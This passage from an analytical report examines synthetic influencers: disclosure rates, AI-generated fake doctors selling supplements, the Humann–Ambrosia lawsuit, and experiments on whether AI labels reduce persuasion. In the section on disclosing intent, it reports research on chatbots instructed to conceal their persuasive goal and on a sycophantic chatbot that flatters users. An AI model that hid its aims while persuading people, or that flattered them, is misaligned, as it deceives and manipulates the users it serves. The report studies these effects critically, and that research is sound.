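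Those percentages correspond to 22 and 18 characters. Only 12 characters lacked clear disclosure, so at least six of the 18 must have been clearly disclosed as artificial while still implying that they had tried something. An AI label evidently doesn't stop an owner from inventing an experience, which supports Protzmann's case for banning such claims outright.

The sample of 34 characters is too small for precise estimates. If the authorities had picked the characters at random, the true share that disclosed could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 79%, and the share that implied they had used a product anywhere from 37% to 69%. But the authorities chose creators to cover a range of topics and follower counts, so even these ranges may be too narrow.

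The authorities also had to recognise a character as artificial before they could count it. If an owner hides a character well, regulators may record it as a human influencer. If the sweep missed ten such characters, the real disclosure rate was 50% (22 of 44). The 65% figure is therefore probably too high for synthetic influencers as a whole.

Influencers in general did worse at disclosing payment. Latvia's consumer authority, the CRPC, reports that 92% of the 228 influencers published commercial content but only one in five consistently disclosed it. The Greek Ministry of Development's *Νέα διεθνής έρευνα αναδεικνύει την ανάγκη για μεγαλύτερη διαφάνεια στο μάρκετινγκ* (2026) ("New international survey highlights the need for greater transparency in marketing") gives similar results from a 2023 European sweep of 576 influencers, in which 97% published commercial content and 20% consistently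 disclosed it. The comparison favours the owners of synthetic influencers, though, because one line in a biography may make a character's nature clear, whereas an influencer has to remember to label every paid post.

The Hungarian authorities noticed that influencers typically didn't make the commercial purpose clear when they promoted their own products. Owners who use their characters to promote their own products may well do the same, so ownership may be the connection that followers are least likely to hear about.

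### AI-generated doctors

The most deceptive accounts may never appear on a regulator's list of influencers to check. On 21 July 2026, The New York Times published a video report on AI-generated doctors who promote supplements. McEvoy (2026), in *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation*, describes ads that gave these characters invented credentials and offices. One ad claimed that a herbal supplement treated kidney disease better than medication. The Times noted that such ads would be illegal on American television but face little enforcement online, where anonymous companies run many of the brands.

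The report featured a 71-year-old woman with an autoimmune condition who ordered moringa pills after seeing ads on Facebook. She later learned that some of the pills were contaminated, and American health agencies linked the product to several salmonella illnesses. A clear AI label stating that the people praising the pills did not exist might have made her hesitate.

The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association for supplement makers, replied that fake experts and illegal disease claims already break the law, and that AI only makes them easier to produce. This is close to the ASA's view that existing rules are adequate. The council wants stronger enforcement and a compulsory federal register of supplements. A register would also help investigators link an anonymous brand to a company, although it wouldn't identify who made the fake doctor.

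The Guardian's June 2026 investigation of AI-generated "customers" also covered non-disclosure agreements. These make owners harder to identify because the people who know which brand is behind a character have promised not to say.

### Humann against Ambrosia Brands

EMARKETER's *AI doctor fakes and phony wellness influencers fuel health scam ads* identifies the woman's pills as Rosabella Moringa. Rosabella is a brand of Ambrosia Brands. In February 2026, a competitor, Humann, sued Ambrosia over the marketing of its beetroot products, alleging that it directed and influenced the creation of hundreds of TikTok videos and ads, many with AI-generated doctors who made unfounded health claims.

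404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* reports that independent creators made the videos and earned a commission when viewers bought through the attached links. Humann says Rosabella coached them in a private chat group. One creator showed on YouTube how he had copied a script from another account, generated two women to perform it and chosen a synthetic voice from a list he had made. The video got 1.3 million views. In another lesson he recommended matching the character's age to the customer's, saying that older viewers would find an older face more relatable.

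Ambrosia argues that Humann hasn't alleged facts that plausibly show Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to the creators' conduct. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it didn't use AI-generated accounts to promote its products. But job advertisements linked to the brand sought editors to make ten AI videos a day from "preset scripts and styles", and its founder gave a Rolex to the creator of the 1.3-million-view video at a company event. These links don't prove that Ambrosia ordered any particular false claim, and no court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

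The case tests whether a brand can profit from invented doctors while leaving the legal risk with the scattered people who generate them. If Ambrosia's defence succeeds, other brands could pay commissions without asking how their sellers make the videos, but they will have a good reason to check if it fails.

The case also shows that ordinary false-advertising law can apply to synthetic influencers without a special rule about AI. But the plaintiff was a competitor, Humann, which had the money to sue and a commercial reason to do so, since it argues that Rosabella's claims undermine public confidence in other beetroot products. A customer who bought one disappointing bottle would have much less reason to sue.

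### No known penalty for hiding that a character is artificial

By early December 2026, no regulator or court appeared to have penalised the owner of a synthetic influencer for failing to disclose that the character was artificial. This is only weak evidence that regulators don't care, because New York's law had been in force for just six months and the EU's labelling rule for four, and investigations often take longer. Platforms have acted faster, for example by suspending Jessica Foster's account.

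Regulators have occasionally pursued human influencers. In 2017 the FTC brought its first case against individual influencers, two YouTubers who had promoted a gambling site without telling viewers that they owned it. They settled without paying a fine. In 2022 Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million after the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged her with promoting a crypto token without disclosing her $250,000 fee. Both cases depended on linking a known person to a financial interest, which is much harder when a synthetic influencer's owner is anonymous and can replace one character with another.

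Most enforcement is much gentler. After the 2026 sweep, the CRPC took no further action over seven of the ten influencers it reviewed, kept watching two and opened a "preventive supervision case" on one. Private lawsuits may put more pressure on brands. Law360's *Gymshark's Paid Influencer 'Army' Hides Ad Deals, Says Suit* describes a proposed class action in New York that accuses Gymshark of paying influencers who didn't disclose the deals.

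Many human influencers still ignore disclosure rules that have been in place for years. Consumer groups in 12 European countries monitored about 650 posts and videos between March and September 2025. In 67% of the food posts, the influencer failed to disclose a partnership with the brand, according to *Food and fast fashion influencers* by BEUC, the groups' umbrella organisation. If human influencers seldom face a penalty and often don't comply, a new labelling rule for synthetic ones will probably need more than the threat of an occasional fine.

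### AI labels inform people but may not protect them

A label can inform followers by giving them a more accurate idea of who is speaking, and it can also protect them by making them harder to persuade. If people have a right to know, as Rosenthal argues, labels only need to inform them. SAG-AFTRA's warnings about fraud and abuse suggest that labels should protect people as well.

People need to be told which videos are AI-generated. When the British consumer group Which? tested whether people could tell real videos from AI-generated ones, 70% failed to identify all of them correctly. A single mistake counted as a failure, so those 70% weren't necessarily guessing. Someone who judges each video correctly 80% of the time would still make at least one mistake in a set of six about 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). But even one mistake can matter, for example if a viewer believes that an AI-generated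 doctor recommending a supplement is real.

The evidence that AI labels protect people is poor. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points out of 100.

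About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. In the unlabelled group, 39% thought a human had written the message and only 31% thought an AI had. But the two groups' opinions changed by almost the same amount, with a difference of 0.11 points. The margin of error rules out the possibility that the label reduced the message's effect by more than about 1.7 points, or roughly a sixth of its average effect.

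Other experiments find that people think less of labelled material. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes a study in which participants judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. These ratings don't contradict the earlier results, because they don't measure whether an argument changes people's minds. Someone can call an argument unconvincing and still move a few points towards its position.

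In an experiment reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) had a representative sample of 3,861 British adults read a news article about universal basic income. Half saw a notice at the end that ChatGPT had generated the article. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but it had no significant effect on support for the policy.

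These results weaken the case for AI labels as protection, but they concern written arguments. Whether a policy would save money doesn't depend on who makes the claim, so readers can reasonably ignore the author. But Petra's claim that a cream cured her redness is worthless once readers know she isn't real and never used it. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to have a larger effect if AI messages become more personal and human-sounding. An AI label on Petra's post might therefore reduce sales, even though the same label doesn't change how persuasive an argument about student athletes is.

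Warnings don't fully cancel the effect of a realistic video either. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) describes an experiment in which deepfakes still influenced people who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake. A viewer who watches a doctor describe a patient's recovery may still be influenced by it, even after reading that neither the doctor nor the patient exists.

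### Ad labels, warnings and disclosure of intent

Ad labels have a similar weakness. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the warning and "Sponsored" labels roughly doubled participants' detection score, to 35.1%, but did not significantly reduce the share who chose a sponsored book.

Many participants may not have connected the label with the chatbot's advice. Even those who had seen the warning and labels throughout became about five points less likely to keep their book after the researchers revealed which books were promoted. If they had fully absorbed the label, they should have learned very little from the announcement.

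Telling people what a speaker is trying to do has worked much better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with a model that argued for one of 60 policies. Everyone used the same model, which was instructed to hide its goal. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and a third saw that label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including its position, its method and the order to conceal its purpose.

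| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label failed even though 98% of those who saw it remembered it. At least 98% of people in every group, including the one with no label, realised that they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. The result doesn't contradict Tomaino's finding that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, because Tomaino's comparison group believed they were talking to a person and hardly anyone in this study did.

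It also limits what the experiment shows about synthetic influencers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their results don't show whether AI labels are useful in a social media feed, where people may not know who or what made a post. Disclosure tends to matter when people learn something new from it. That happens much more often with an AI label on an unfamiliar photorealistic influencer than with one on a chatbot.

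People who read the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A campaign would therefore have little reason to publish such a notice voluntarily and a strong reason to describe its instructions as blandly as possible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

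If covert influence is harmful because people can't take it into account, the experiment is encouraging, since telling participants about the attempt roughly halved its effect. But the remaining shift of 6.3 points is substantial, so disclosing the chatbot's intent did not make it harmless. Such notices may also become less effective if people see them every day.

A more general warning had less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a test of three notices on a chatbot that flattered its users, with 2,610 participants. A plain AI label had no measured effect on how people saw the chatbot. Warnings that it was sycophantic made people trust it slightly less and consider it less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

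The two experiments differ in many ways, so we can't be sure why one notice worked and the other didn't. One plausible reason is that a user told "this system has instructions to make you support this policy" knows what to watch for, while a user told "this system tends to flatter" still has to work out which sentences are flattery.

### What is known about naming the owner

None of these experiments tested whether naming a character's owner makes people harder to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's came closest, but their notice revealed the chatbot's instructions rather than its owner's name. All three groups had already heard that the chatbot was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". They still moved by about 13 points unless they also saw the instructions.

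This suggests that a bare "#FromTrader[X]" tag may not work well, particularly when X is an unknown agency. But every group knew about the campaign, so this isn't a proper test, and people who didn't know about it might have moved even further. A familiar name, such as a health ministry's, could also reveal the intent by itself.

If followers don't know the owner, a slightly longer disclosure might work better, such as "Bright Meadow Media runs this character, and the maker of this cream approved the caption." For an AI-driven persona, the owner could publish the instructions that concern a product or political position. If the owner also published the full system prompt, it would be too long for most followers to read, but a journalist could compare it with the published excerpt.

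Mertens and Goetghebuer are right, on this evidence, that an AI label is not enough. The evidence is much weaker for their particular remedy.

### When only some posts have labels

Labels can also affect posts that don't have them. When researchers put credibility warnings on only some items, people find the items without warnings more believable, according to earlier work reviewed in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). This "implied truth effect" persisted even when researchers explained to participants how the labelling worked.

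Those warnings concerned disputed content, but AI labels could plausibly have the same effect. Suppose a feed contains 100 photorealistic people, 60 real and 40 invented. Without labels, a person picked at random has a 60% chance of being real. If owners label 65% of the invented people, as in the sweep, 26 have labels and 14 don't. An unlabeled person picked at random then has an 81% chance of being real (60 of 74).

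The viewer is therefore right to trust an unlabelled face more than before. But she may treat the missing label as proof and believe all 74, including the 14 whose owners broke the rule and would benefit from everyone else's honesty. This would be much less of a problem if nearly every owner complied or if viewers knew how many didn't.

Labels can also reduce trust in the people who use them honestly. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use lowered trust. Both this paper and the eye-tracking paper describe another experiment, which used Airbnb hosts' profiles. Telling people that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles.

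Instagram is such a mixture. An honest owner who labels a character may lose some trust, while a dishonest one may gain some by leaving the label off. Good enforcement could cancel that advantage, but occasional enforcement probably won't. This is the best argument for making platforms check for hidden marks and add labels themselves, as China requires, rather than relying entirely on owners.

Wang and colleagues found no sign that an AI label on one article made people more worried about misinformation in general, one of the feared side effects of labeling. But a single label in a survey is a weak test of what happens after people see thousands of them.

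### A test of owners and a test of followers

To measure compliance properly, researchers need to know that a character is artificial without relying on its owner to disclose it. They could pose as a small brand and commission a post from each of 200 agencies that offer synthetic influencers. They would pay the normal fee and cancel each post just before publication. They would record whether the agency added the right labels without being asked, and whether it invented an experience with the product. In half of the orders, they would ask the agency to leave the labels out, to see how many refused.

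If the test covered 200 agencies and found that 65% complied, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, compared with about 16 for the sweep's 34 characters. The test would still miss anonymous owners who don't take orders from strangers, so it would probably also overstate compliance, but by less than the sweep.

A platform that ran the proposed sales trial of AI notices could also test whether other kinds of label work. Some viewers would see an ad label, others would see the names of the agency and the manufacturer, and a third group would see those names and a sentence about what the manufacturer had asked the character to say. The platform would also vary how many of the other synthetic characters in each viewer's feed had labels, from none to all.

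It would then ask a sample of viewers who they thought was speaking, who controlled the character and how much they trusted several unlabelled people, some real and some invented. Fairly small samples can answer these questions. If a notice raised the share of viewers who knew who controlled Petra from 10% to 30%, about 59 people in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the increase, because (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.2² is roughly 59. Detecting a 10% fall in sales of her cream would take about 148,000 people in each group.

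If the names alone reduced sales, the case for "#FromTrader" would be much stronger. If only the sentence about the manufacturer's request reduced sales, lawmakers should require owners to disclose their purpose as well as their identity. If partial labelling led people to trust unlabelled invented characters as much as they trust real people, a rule that most owners obeyed could leave followers more vulnerable to the owners who disobeyed it.
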